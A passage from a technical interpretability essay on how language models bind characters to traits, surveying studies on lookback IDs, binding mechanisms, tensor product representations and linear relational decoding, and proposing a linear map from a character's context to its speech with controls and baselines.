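Another objection comes from models' behaviour. Ullman (2023) argued that large language models fail theory-of-mind tasks after trivial changes, which suggests they had learned the form of the usual stories. He tested models that are now several years old, so newer ones may do better. Other researchers have proposed counting a representation as a belief only if it meets standards of accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. Accurate probes meet at most some of these standards.

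The lookback experiments go further because they explain how the model reaches its answer. But most of their stories require very little theory of mind. Each character fills one container, and the answer is either what a container really holds or "unknown", so no character has a false belief. The same lookups could answer "What did Ruth put in the cup?" The prompt also gives the model the rules, including that characters form beliefs only about actions they perform or can observe.

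A second set of stories makes more use of the characters' points of view. If the story adds that Colin can observe Ruth's actions, the right answer about Colin and the cup changes from "unknown" to "coffee". Prakash and colleagues propose that the model creates another ID for this sentence and later looks back to it. To test this, they copied activations from a story in which one character can see the other into one in which he cannot:

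| Activations copied | Layers where the answer changed |
|---|---|
| The sentence about who can see whom | 10 to 23 |
| The question and answer | after 31 |
| Both | 10 onwards |

Between layers 24 and 31, neither part was enough by itself, as we would expect if the model had already made two copies of the ID but hadn't yet used one to find the other. The researchers are less sure what the lookback retrieves, but they think it is probably the ordering ID of the character being watched.

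They also tested Llama 3 70B on BigToM, an existing set of stories that does include false beliefs, and found lookbacks at similar layers. But the directions that represented the ordering IDs differed significantly between the two sets of stories, so a probe trained on one set might fail on the other even though the model goes through the same steps. When the researchers added a third character, all three models could still answer if no character could see another, but none was consistently right when some characters could see others. The researchers warn against taking any of these results as evidence of human-like cognition.

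### Twenty people in one text

With two or three characters, an ordering ID is enough to find the right one. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) tested longer lists, with up to twenty groups of associated words, on nine Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. They ran all nine on two tasks, and two of the models on ten.

They compared three ways in which a model could retrieve a fact. A *positional* mechanism finds the group by its place in the list. A *lexical* mechanism finds the group that contains the word in the question. A *reflexive* mechanism uses a pointer that leads directly to the answer. To separate them, the researchers again copied activations between two texts:

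- **Original:** Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, and Tim loves tea. What does Tim love?
- **Second text:** Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, and Tim loves tea. What does Ann love?

They took the activation at the last token of the second text, just before the model retrieves "pie", and put it into the original. Each mechanism then predicts a different answer:

| Mechanism | Information copied | Answer in the original text |
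|---|---|---|
| Positional | "second group" | jam |
| Lexical | "Ann" | ale |
| Reflexive | pointer to "pie" | pie |

If the activation had no effect, the answer would still be tea.

In Gemma 2 2B, the positional mechanism almost entirely determined the answer when it pointed to the first or last group. When it pointed to the middle of a list of twenty, it accounted for only about 20% of answers. Many of the others came from neighbouring groups, as if the positional signal were only approximate. A model that keeps track of a large cast poorly might therefore attribute Colin's history to the character introduced just before or after him.

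In the middle of the list, the model relies more on the lexical and reflexive mechanisms. Which of the two matters more depends on the order of the words within a group. In "Tim loves tea", the model can add information about Tim to the activation at "tea", then use it to answer a later question about what Tim loves. But it cannot add information about tea to the activation at "Tim", because "tea" comes later. To answer "Who loves tea?", the model has to create a pointer to Tim instead.

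The same might apply to a script, where two opening notes with the same meaning could affect Colin's lines through different mechanisms. If the note reads "Colin is the new apprentice", the cue "Colin:" could lead the model to "apprentice" through the lexical mechanism. If it reads "The new apprentice is Colin", the model might need the reflexive mechanism.

The reflexive mechanism is easy to confuse with the answer itself, since both lead to "pie". The researchers therefore repeated the experiment with "cod", an answer that did not appear in the original text. Copying the activation at the layer just before retrieval did not make the model answer "cod", which is what we would expect if the activation contained a pointer to a word missing from that text. Copying it one layer later did, so by then the activation contained the word.

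Gur-Arieh and colleagues combined the three mechanisms in a formula that gives each group i a score:

score(i) = w(pos) · N(i; P, σ²) + w(lex) · [i = L] + w(ref) · [i = R]

P, L and R are the groups that the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms point to. Each square bracket equals 1 if the condition inside it is true and 0 otherwise. N is a normal curve centred on P. Its width σ depends on P's place in the list, so the formula can spread the positional signal more widely in the middle of the list. The weights w(lex) and w(ref) also vary with position.

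They fitted this formula to Gemma 2 2B's answers on one task and compared its predictions with the model's actual probabilities. The formula scored 0.95 on average, on a scale where 1 means the two distributions are identical. A formula in which the positional mechanism points to exactly one group scored 0.44, slightly worse than the 0.50 for giving every group the same probability. These scores measure how similar the distributions are, not the percentage of answers predicted correctly. Each of the model's distributions was an average over 150 interventions.

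The effect of leaving out one mechanism depended on the answer's position in its group, as the explanation above predicts. When the answer came first, removing the reflexive term lowered the score from 0.95 to 0.69, while removing the lexical term lowered it to 0.94. When the answer came last in a group of three, removing the lexical term lowered the score from 0.94 to 0.75, while removing the reflexive term lowered it to 0.92.

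The researchers also put filler sentences between the groups to make the text more like ordinary prose. The pattern changed little at first, but with about 10,000 tokens of filler, the lexical mechanism weakened and the positional information for the first half of the list almost disappeared, except for the first group. This may partly explain why models often miss facts in the middle of long texts. A result from a half-page script may therefore not apply to a character who enters in the middle of a novel.

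### Fillers and roles

In the binding experiments, each person and each country has its own activation, so adding a mark to each is enough to distinguish the pairs. This fails if one vector has to represent both pairs, because in Feng and Steinhardt's formula, the sum of the activations at the two countries is the same whether France or Thailand has the first mark.

A *tensor product representation* avoids this problem by multiplying where the binding ID formula adds. Each person or thing is a *filler*, each position in a structure is a *role*, and both have vectors. The representation of a sentence is

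T = Σ f rᵀ

where each f is a filler and r is its role. The product f rᵀ is a matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the i-th entry of f times the j-th entry of r. The idea dates from the 1980s. In August 2026, Zhang and McCoy proposed it as an explanation for why several methods of studying activations work.

Take the sentence "Ruth helps Colin", and leave out the verb to keep the example small. Suppose the vectors are

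f(Ruth) = (1, 0) and f(Colin) = (0, 1)

r(subject) = (1, 0) and r(object) = (1, 1)

Then the two possible sentences have these matrices:

| | "Ruth helps Colin" | "Colin helps Ruth" |
|---|---|---|
| First row of T | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| Second row of T | (1, 1) | (1, 0) |

Simply adding the fillers would give (1, 1) for both sentences, but the matrices differ. To find out who is helping, we need an *unbinding vector* u whose product with r(subject) is 1 and whose product with r(object) is 0. Here that vector is u = (1, −1). Multiplying the first matrix by u gives

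T u = (1·1 + 0·(−1), 1·1 + 1·(−1)) = (1, 0)

which is the vector for Ruth. The second matrix gives (0, 1), the vector for Colin. For the object, the unbinding vector is (0, 1), and the same calculation returns Colin for the first sentence and Ruth for the second.

A model's activation is not itself such a matrix. Zhang and McCoy assume that it is a linear function of one:

h = W vec(T) + b

Here vec(T) is the matrix written out as one long vector. This W turns a sentence's structure into an activation and has nothing to do with the W of the context-to-speech map. After fitting the fillers, the roles, W and b to a model's activations, they could build a probe without training it on labels for the subject. The probe first reverses the formula for h to estimate T, then multiplies the result by u, and finally compares it with every filler. All three steps are linear, so they combine into one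 set of weights:

scores = F (uᵀ ⊗ I) W⁺ (h − b)

F has one filler in each row, W⁺ approximately reverses W, and the term in brackets multiplies by u. In the example, the scores for the subject of "Ruth helps Colin" would be 1 for Ruth and 0 for Colin.

They tested such probes on sentences like "the tutor will help the engineer", with 77 occupations and five verbs. The constructed probe for the subject was right 89.6% of the time on ModernBERT, a model that turns sentences into vectors, while an ordinary trained probe was right 99.3% of the time. On EmbeddingGemma, another such model, the constructed probe scored 100% and the trained one 99.8%. The constructed probes for subject and object use the same fillers and differ only in u, which suggests that a model may represent Ruth the same way whether she helps somebody or somebody helps her.

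They also used the formula to predict how an activation should change when the subject of a sentence changes. Three language models had to complete sentences such as "the student will be seen by the", where the answer was the subject of the preceding sentence. Activations built with the predicted change had almost exactly the same effect on the models' answers as real ones, with correlations above 0.999 across layers and positions. Many of those positions have little effect with either kind of activation, which makes a high correlation easier to reach. Still, this is evidence that the structure affects the models' output, as well as being useful for probes.

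In one of the smaller experiments, a probe missed information that the network had. A recurrent network learned to reverse lists of six numbers without error, yet a linear probe recovered the first number only 58.7% of the time. When the fitted formula replaced the network's internal state, the rest of the network still produced the correct list in over 99.9% of cases.

The main limitation is that every sentence had the same form. In a story, Colin may be the subject of one sentence and the object of the next, as well as the apprentice and the second speaker. It isn't clear which of these counts as his role, or whether a model keeps the same role for him throughout. The ordering IDs in the lookback experiments are one possible answer for very short stories, but their directions changed between sets of stories.

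### Stored but not used

In the lookback experiments, the models both stored the relevant facts and used them, but models do not always use what they store. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) studied cases where a model has to use new meanings that a text gives to things. Models with public weights often struggled to use these meanings, even when their activations encoded them. Leading closed reasoning models were also unreliable on one of the two tasks.

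Suppose Ruth and Colin use "green" to mean that a bicycle is ready for collection. A probe might recover this meaning from the activations at "green", and the model might still have Colin tell a customer that a green bicycle needs another day. The study did not test fictional characters, but a model could likewise read about a trait such as Colin's patience, encode it, and still write an impatient line for him.

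## A linear map from a character's context to the character's speech

A researcher could measure how much of what a model encodes about Colin is also present in the activations over his lines by trying to predict those activations. The context-to-speech map, s = Wc + b, predicts a character's speech vector s from the context vector c, using the same W and b for every character.

No published study appears to have fitted this map, although the data for it exist. For each of their 406 characters, Frising and Balcells stored average activations over the prompt and over the reply, but they did not fit a matrix from one to the other.

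In the closest published regression, Lu and colleagues predicted a response's position on the Assistant Axis from a text encoder's vector for the user's message. Their regression predicts one number instead of thousands, and its input represents the latest message instead of the character. The same vectors explained only 10% of the variance in how far a response had moved from the previous one. Since the position depended mostly on the latest message, a speech vector for Colin should average over his replies to many different messages.

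An older line of work predicts a character's words instead of activations. Vincent, Sumner and colleagues (2023), in *Personalised Language Modelling of Screen Characters Using Rich Metadata Annotations*, gave language models annotations about characters and their films. The annotations helped modestly, lowering perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts the next word) by up to 6.5% compared with a model of the same size.

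### Decoding a fact with one matrix

Speaking as Colin is a little like answering a question about him, and researchers have studied linear maps for questions in some detail. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, gave GPT-J prompts such as "Miles Davis plays the", which it completes with "trumpet". They tested whether a linear function of the activation at "Davis" could replace the rest of the model's computation:

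o ≈ βWx + b

Here x is the subject's activation at an intermediate layer, and o is the last-layer activation from which the model predicts the answer. Each relation, such as "plays the instrument", has its own W and b, which are the same for every subject.

The researchers computed W from Jacobians rather than fitting it by regression. For each of eight example subjects, they computed the Jacobian, a matrix that gives how much each entry of o changes when one entry of x changes slightly. W is the average of the eight Jacobians, and b is the average of o − Jx, where J is each example's own Jacobian. The products Wx were too small, so the researchers multiplied them by a number β greater than 1.

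Hernandez and colleagues called a map faithful when it gave the same first token as the full model for new subjects. For 48% of the 47 relations, the map was faithful for most subjects. The other maps failed even though the full model could answer correctly. For example, GPT-J correctly named the chief executives of 69 companies, but no linear method agreed with it more than 6% of the time. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that the set of possible names may be too large for a linear code at a single layer.

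Using the subject's activation unchanged worked badly, and so did adding an offset without a matrix. The map for the sport an athlete plays worked from layer 7 to layer 17 and then failed abruptly, perhaps because later layers discard facts about the subject to make room for information about the next word. Taking Colin's context vector from a late layer might cause the same problem.

A linear map can also recover a fact that the model does not state. When the researchers used prompts meant to make GPT-J repeat a falsehood, the model gave the true answer in 2% or 3% of cases, depending on the kind of prompt. Their map, applied to the last mention of the subject, gave the true answer in 54% or 63%. For Colin, a map might predict patient speech from a note that calls him patient, even when the model is about to write an impatient line.

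### What the subject's vector already contains

Hernandez and colleagues found that some relations are much more linear than others. *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues, 2026) attributes much of this difference to the subject's vector. On OLMo-3-7B, a linear map matched the model's output 87.5% of the time for a country's capital but 7.5% of the time for a person's father.

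They built an "entity lens" from the neutral prompt "{} is known for". The lens averages the Jacobians for other entities of the same type and applies the result to a subject's activation, which gives a ranking of words. They checked how highly the lens ranked the model's answer to a question such as who the person's father is, even though the lens was built without any information about fathers. Across 28 relations, this ranking correlated at 0.74 with the faithfulness of the relation's own map. The correlation stayed between 0.70 and 0.80 when they left out each type of subject in turn.

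Relations with few possible answers were an exception. A map from names to genders was more faithful than the lens predicted, since there were only two possible answers. Similarly, a context-to-speech map could separate patient characters from impatient ones without distinguishing one patient character from another.

If this account is right, the map for characters needs a context vector that already contains the character's traits. For famous people, early layers can look up many attributes from the name. The weights store no attributes for an invented character like Colin, and his first mention comes before his description, so the vector has to come from later tokens.

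Valer, Gresele and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models*, studied a case closer to a character's description, since the information comes from the text. They gave Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B a sentence and a question about it, for example whether its tense was past, present or future. A probe then had to predict the model's answers from the activation for the sentence alone:

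P(answer y) = exp(w(y)·h + b(y)) / Σ exp(w(y′)·h + b(y′))

The researchers fitted the weights by minimising the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the probe's probabilities are from the model's. In the middle layers, the F1 score against the model's own answers (a measure of agreement with a maximum of 1) was about 0.90 or higher for tense and truthfulness in both models. For identifying a sentence's language, the score was 0.98 for Llama but 0.62 for Gemma. The Jacobian method missed several relations that this probe found.

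When a model gives nearly the same answer to every input, a probe can match it without using the activation. Gemma's answers about whether a sentence was subjective came close to this. Similarly, if a model's characters all sound alike, the offset b can predict every character's speech without W.

Larger datasets can also change the result. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) fits linear maps for facts about people, companies, buildings and other subjects, and tests them on subjects absent from training. Each map must rank the vector for the correct answer above those for the rest of the vocabulary. The score is the mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the right answer always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second. At the best layers, it averaged 0.69 for people and 0.44 for films. Hernandez and colleagues, working from only a few examples, had reported no linear encoding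 for this kind of target.

### Maps between layers and positions

The context-to-speech map predicts one activation from another, and this also has precedents. Yom Din, Karidi and colleagues (2023), in *Jump to Conclusions*, fitted a matrix A that predicts a token's activation at a later layer from its activation at an earlier one, by minimising

Σ ‖A h(early) − h(late)‖²

For a version of GPT-2 whose activations have 1,600 entries, they fitted A on 9,000 sentences and tested it on 3,000, using one random position in each sentence. They compared A with the identity map, which assumes the activation does not change between layers. A predicted later activations better than the identity map throughout the network. In BERT, the identity map failed completely between most layers.

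These maps work within a single token position. In *Future Lens*, Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) instead tried to use a single activation in GPT-J to predict the last-layer activation at a later token, up to three positions ahead. After "Madison Square Garden is located in", for example, the model predicts "New", and the activation at "in" may already encode "York".

They trained the linear maps on 100,000 tokens. They also trained a short artificial prompt and inserted the activation into it, so that the model's own layers could decode the information. At its best, the prompt recovered the following token with over 48% accuracy, compared with 20.1% for a baseline that used only pairs of adjacent words. The linear map did worse than the prompt for every category of token, so it missed some of the information that the model's layers could decode from the activation.

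A recent use of the method shows how such a forecast can affect the current word. English speakers choose between "a" and "an" by the sound of the next word. *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?* (2026) reports that, in late layers, the activation where the model chooses the article already contains a forecast of the word after the article. The paper's map uses an orthogonal matrix, which can rotate or reflect a vector but not stretch it, so its inverse is its transpose.

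Predicting the next word or two is much easier than predicting how Colin will speak ten lines later. Ruth may have insulted him between his description and his line, and a fixed matrix applied to the description can't account for that. Averaging over many scenes should remove some of these influences, which is a good reason to use speech vectors instead of single activations.

### Predicting activations from a speaker's identity

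The encoding probe that Shen and colleagues used on recorded speech also has an activation as its output. Its inputs are known properties of the recording, including a label for the speaker's voice, the speech sounds and acoustic measurements such as pitch. They fitted a ridge regression and computed the unexplained variance,

UV = Σ ‖h − ĥ‖² / Σ ‖h − mean(h)‖²

where ĥ is the predicted activation. They then left out one group of properties, fitted the regression again and measured how much UV rose.

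In the ordinary model and in one fine-tuned to transcribe speech, leaving out the speaker raised UV less than leaving out either the sounds or the acoustics. In a third version, fine-tuned to recognise voices, leaving out the speaker raised UV almost to 1 in the top layers. Other probes could still identify speech sounds from those layers, even though the sounds accounted for almost none of the variance.

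Similarly, a character such as Colin may be easy to identify from the activations over his lines even if most of the variance in those activations comes from the words. In that case, a context-to-speech map with a low R² (1 − UV) might still predict most of what is specific to him.

An encoding probe with speaker labels cannot make a prediction for a new speaker, because the label has no weights until the regression has seen that person. A context vector solves this problem. With topic and listener added, the regression for characters would be

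s = W c + U t + V l + b

Here t describes the topic and l the listener. Leaving out c would show how much it adds to t and l. However, Shen and colleagues warn that a group's contribution also depends on how many numbers it contains, so a context vector with thousands of entries would have an advantage over a short list of topics.

The listener belongs in the regression because people speak differently to different people. Occhipinti and colleagues give the example of a young woman who loves cinema but may never mention it when talking to her small daughter. They found that models adapted easily to new topics but had more trouble with unfamiliar listeners. If Colin only talks to Ruth, his speech vector will partly reflect how people talk to Ruth.

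### A fit with four characters

Suppose activations had only two entries. The bicycle shop also has a bookkeeper, Nadia, and a regular customer, Frank. The researcher fits the map to Ruth, Colin and Nadia and keeps Frank for the test.

| | Context vector c | Speech vector s |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth | (0, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Colin | (1, 0) | (3, 1) |
| Nadia | (0, 1) | (0, 2) |
| Frank (held out) | (1, 1) | (2.2, 2.7) |

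Ruth's context vector is zero, so her speech vector gives the offset, b = (1, 0). Subtracting b from Colin's speech vector leaves (2, 1), which is the first column of W. Doing the same for Nadia gives (−1, 2), the second column. The prediction for Frank is

Wc + b = (2·1 − 1·1, 1·1 + 2·1) + (1, 0) = (2, 3)

The prediction is 0.36 from Frank's real speech vector and more than 2 from each of the other three characters' speech vectors, so the map correctly identifies Frank.

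The map also fits the three training characters exactly, but that is no evidence for it. W and b contain six unknown numbers, and three speech vectors provide six equations. To see the problem, give Ruth's context Colin's speech vector, Colin's context Nadia's, and Nadia's context Ruth's. A new W and b fit these wrong pairs exactly too. Only Frank reveals the difference:

| Method | Training error | Prediction for Frank | Distance from his speech |
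|---|---|---|---|
| Map with the correct pairs | 0 | (2, 3) | 0.36 |
| Map with the shuffled pairs | 0 | (−2, 1) | 4.53 |
| Average training speech vector | above 0 | (1.33, 1) | 1.91 |
| His context vector, unchanged | above 0 | (1, 1) | 2.08 |

### A hundred characters and 5,120 dimensions

The problem is much worse with real activations. If activations have 5,120 entries, each entry of the speech vector depends on 5,120 weights and an offset. A hundred characters give only a hundred equations for these 5,121 unknowns. Unless the context vectors are redundant, infinitely many matrices fit all hundred characters perfectly. This would be true even if the speech vectors were random numbers.

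Yom Din and colleagues had almost six training examples for every entry of an activation. Matching that ratio at this width would require 28,800 characters. Collecting more lines from the same hundred characters does not help much. Every line by Colin, for example, has the same context vector, so more of his lines make his speech vector more accurate but do not add a training example.

*Ridge regression* handles this with its penalty on large weights. The researcher should choose the penalty's strength, λ, on a separate group of characters who are in neither the training set nor the test set. A large λ pulls every prediction towards the average speech vector. The prediction for a new character always has the form

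ŝ = mean(s) + Σ a(i) · (s(i) − mean(s))

where s(i) is the speech vector of training character i and the weight a(i) depends on how the new context compares with the training contexts. Frank's predicted speech is therefore a blend of the training characters' speech. With a hundred of them, the predictions can vary along at most 99 directions, and the map will miss anything in Frank's voice that lies outside these. A poor result would not show that the true relationship is nonlinear, since there may simply be too few characters.

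A *low-rank* fit restricts the matrix more directly. The researcher could reduce both kinds of vector to their ten leading principal components, computed from the training characters only, and fit a 10-by-10 matrix with ten offsets. This requires estimating 110 numbers from 1,000. The role vectors from the Assistant Axis study suggest that ten components might be enough to capture broad differences between characters, but they would probably lose finer ones, such as those between two apologetic apprentices.

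The Jacobian method is a third option. Each Jacobian for a character would contain over 26 million numbers, so even eight characters would provide far more information about W than eight pairs of vectors. Hernandez and colleagues found that their maps did better than a regression on the same eight examples. But a Jacobian describes small changes around one character, and Valer and colleagues' results suggest that it can miss linear relationships that a fitted probe would find.

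Whatever the method, the test should be retrieval among held-out characters. For each of 50 new characters, the map predicts a speech vector, and the researcher checks which of the 50 real speech vectors is closest. Random guessing would be right 2% of the time and have a mean reciprocal rank of about 0.09. If the answers were independent, guessing would get four or more right in slightly under 2% of such tests.

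Speech vectors share a large common component, so the researcher should subtract the training average before comparing them. The candidates should also include characters from the same work. Otherwise, a map that only detects Victorian novels could retrieve a Victorian character fairly often.

### The argument from binding

In the example, Frank had his own context vector. But in a script, the same note may describe several people, and the speaker cue determines whose description matters for the next line, which is a problem for a single matrix.

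Consider two scripts. In script 1, Ruth is blunt and Colin is apologetic. In script 2, the note exchanges their descriptions. Let a be how apologetic a line is, with 1 for an apologetic speaker and 0 for a blunt one:

| | Ruth speaks | Colin speaks |
|---|---|---|
| Script 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Script 2 | 1 | 0 |

If c is the average activation over the whole note, it is the same for both speakers within a script, so Wc + b predicts the same speech for Ruth and Colin. Adding a vector q for the cue does not solve the problem. Suppose that

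a = w·c + v·q + b

The prediction for Colin in script 1 plus the prediction for Ruth in script 2 includes each script once and each cue once. So does the sum of the predictions for the other two cells, so the two sums must be equal. But the correct values add up to 2 for one pair and 0 for the other, so no choice of weights can fit both, however many dimensions the vectors have.

The missing ingredient is a product of context and cue:

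a = cᵀMq + b

This means using a different set of weights for each cue. The linear maps for relations already do this, with a separate matrix for each question, and "Ruth:" and "Colin:" are in effect two questions about the same note. Attention can compute such products, and in the tensor product account, multiplying by a role retrieves its filler.

*A Bag of Concepts?* (2026) accounts for this limitation when testing whether a model's activations link people to their roles in a sentence. It includes a quadratic probe, which can form a product that a linear probe cannot. It also varies which person comes first independently of which one acts, and each test holds out every sentence about one pair of concepts. A study of characters could similarly vary who has which description, who enters first and who speaks.

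A single matrix can still be enough if the context vector is already specific to the character. For Ruth and Colin, the researcher could get such a vector by averaging only over the clause about each person, but would then be doing the binding by choosing the tokens. This is easy with a tidy note and hard in a novel, where facts about Colin may be scattered over chapters that call him "he" or "the apprentice".

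The colon after "Colin" is another possible source. By that point, the model may have collected the relevant facts itself, and the activations there closely predicted the emotion of Claude's replies. However, a map from the colon to the speech would cover only the last step, not how information from Colin's description reached the colon, which is most of what the hypothesis is meant to explain.

Frising and Balcells' prompts each describe one character, so a successful fit to their data would not show whether the map works when two people share a context. A researcher could test this by fitting the map to such prompts and then applying it to scripts like the two above. If the map failed on the scripts but a model with the product term succeeded, the single matrix's fit to the prompts would have depended on each prompt describing only one character.

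### Identical lines and new names

Good retrieval on held-out characters could still come from differences in what the characters say. The best control is to give all the characters the same lines, such as "Yes, of course" and "I'll look at it tomorrow." Most of the activation for each line will reflect the shared words, so the researcher should subtract that line's average over characters.

Lampinen and colleagues found that replayed scripts changed a model's representations much as its own conversations did, so the experiment should still be meaningful with fixed lines. In the emotion study, a probe for a character's mood stayed well above chance even when the mood could not be inferred from the wording of the dialogue. This suggests that retrieval would fall sharply with identical lines but stay above chance. If it fell to chance, that would mean the map had mostly been predicting vocabulary.

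The researcher should also swap the characters' names throughout, including the names they call each other. If the map has captured their traits, each prediction should follow the description rather than the name. Judging by the binding experiments, this is likely for two invented characters but less likely for a large cast.

A map fitted to a famous character such as Tony Soprano may use facts about him from the training data that are in neither his description nor his lines. The test set should therefore come from unseen works. The map could be fitted on famous characters, since there are many, and tested on new ones. Its performance would probably drop, as the differences between characters shrank when the cast of *The Office* got new names.

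### Baselines for the map

A useful study would compare the map with several simpler predictions:

| Baseline | Predicted speech vector |
|---|---|
| Average | mean(s) |
| Identity map | c |
| Translation | c + mean(s) − mean(c) |
| Shuffled pairs | W and b fitted to mismatched contexts and speech |
| Text only | W and b fitted to a sentence encoder's vectors for the descriptions |

The *identity map* did badly for relations, where the context and the answer came from different layers. It should do better when both vectors come from the same layer, because Frising and Balcells found similar trait directions in the prompt and the reply. The translation should help further by correcting for the difference in averages.

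If translation retrieves as many held-out characters as the fitted matrix W, the relationship is still linear, but W is no improvement over translation. The model would be carrying the character's vector forward largely unchanged. The emotion results suggest that W could improve on translation, since the vectors from stories and from present speakers overlapped but were not interchangeable.

The text-only baseline will probably be the hardest to beat. A text encoder did well on the Assistant Axis, but on preferences it did worse than the model's own activations. A modest advantage for the context vectors would fit both results. The clearest comparison would use identical lines.

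Danilov and colleagues found differences between personas and story characters, so a fit that includes both needs a separate offset for each kind. Otherwise, a general difference between the two kinds could raise the R² without making the map any better at telling individuals apart. A map that works in the opening turns should also be tested on later ones, because Lampinen and colleagues found that representations can change greatly during a conversation.

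### Steering with a predicted vector

None of these tests shows that the predicted vector would make the model speak like the character. For this, the researcher needs a held-out character such as Frank and a prompt that does not describe him. The map predicts his speech vector from his description elsewhere, and the researcher adds the part that differs from the average while the model writes:

h(steered) = h + α(ŝ − mean(s))

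A judge who has not seen the prompt then tries to match the lines to the right description. The judge should see many lines at once, because Michel and colleagues found that voices were far easier to recognise from a chapter's quotations than from a single quotation.

The nearest precedent is *Learning to Steer* (2025), which studies models that process images as well as text. It uses two prompts for each input, one that calls for the desired behaviour and one that calls for its opposite. The difference between the resulting activations is a steering vector for that input. Since suitable prompts will not be available for every new input, the method then learns to predict the vector from the input's context. A linear map would similarly predict a character's speech vector from the character's context.

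Earlier steering results suggest that broad traits would be easier to produce than an individual voice. Steering Llama with directions from the prompt average changed its answers to a personality questionnaire but had little effect on its open-ended replies. A judge might therefore recognise that Frank is outgoing without being able to tell him from another outgoing customer, so the wrong candidates should include characters with similar traits.

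The researcher should compare the effect with that of Frank's real speech vector, which shows how much steering could achieve if the prediction were perfect. It is just as important to compare it with the effects of vectors predicted for other characters, vectors predicted by the text-only baseline, and a random vector of the same length.

Steering can succeed even when the map is inaccurate, because a vector can push the model towards the right character while being a poor estimate of that character's speech. Hernandez and colleagues used their maps in reverse, editing a subject so that the model gave a different answer, and for almost every relation the edits succeeded more often than the maps' predictions did. A study should therefore report retrieval and steering separately.
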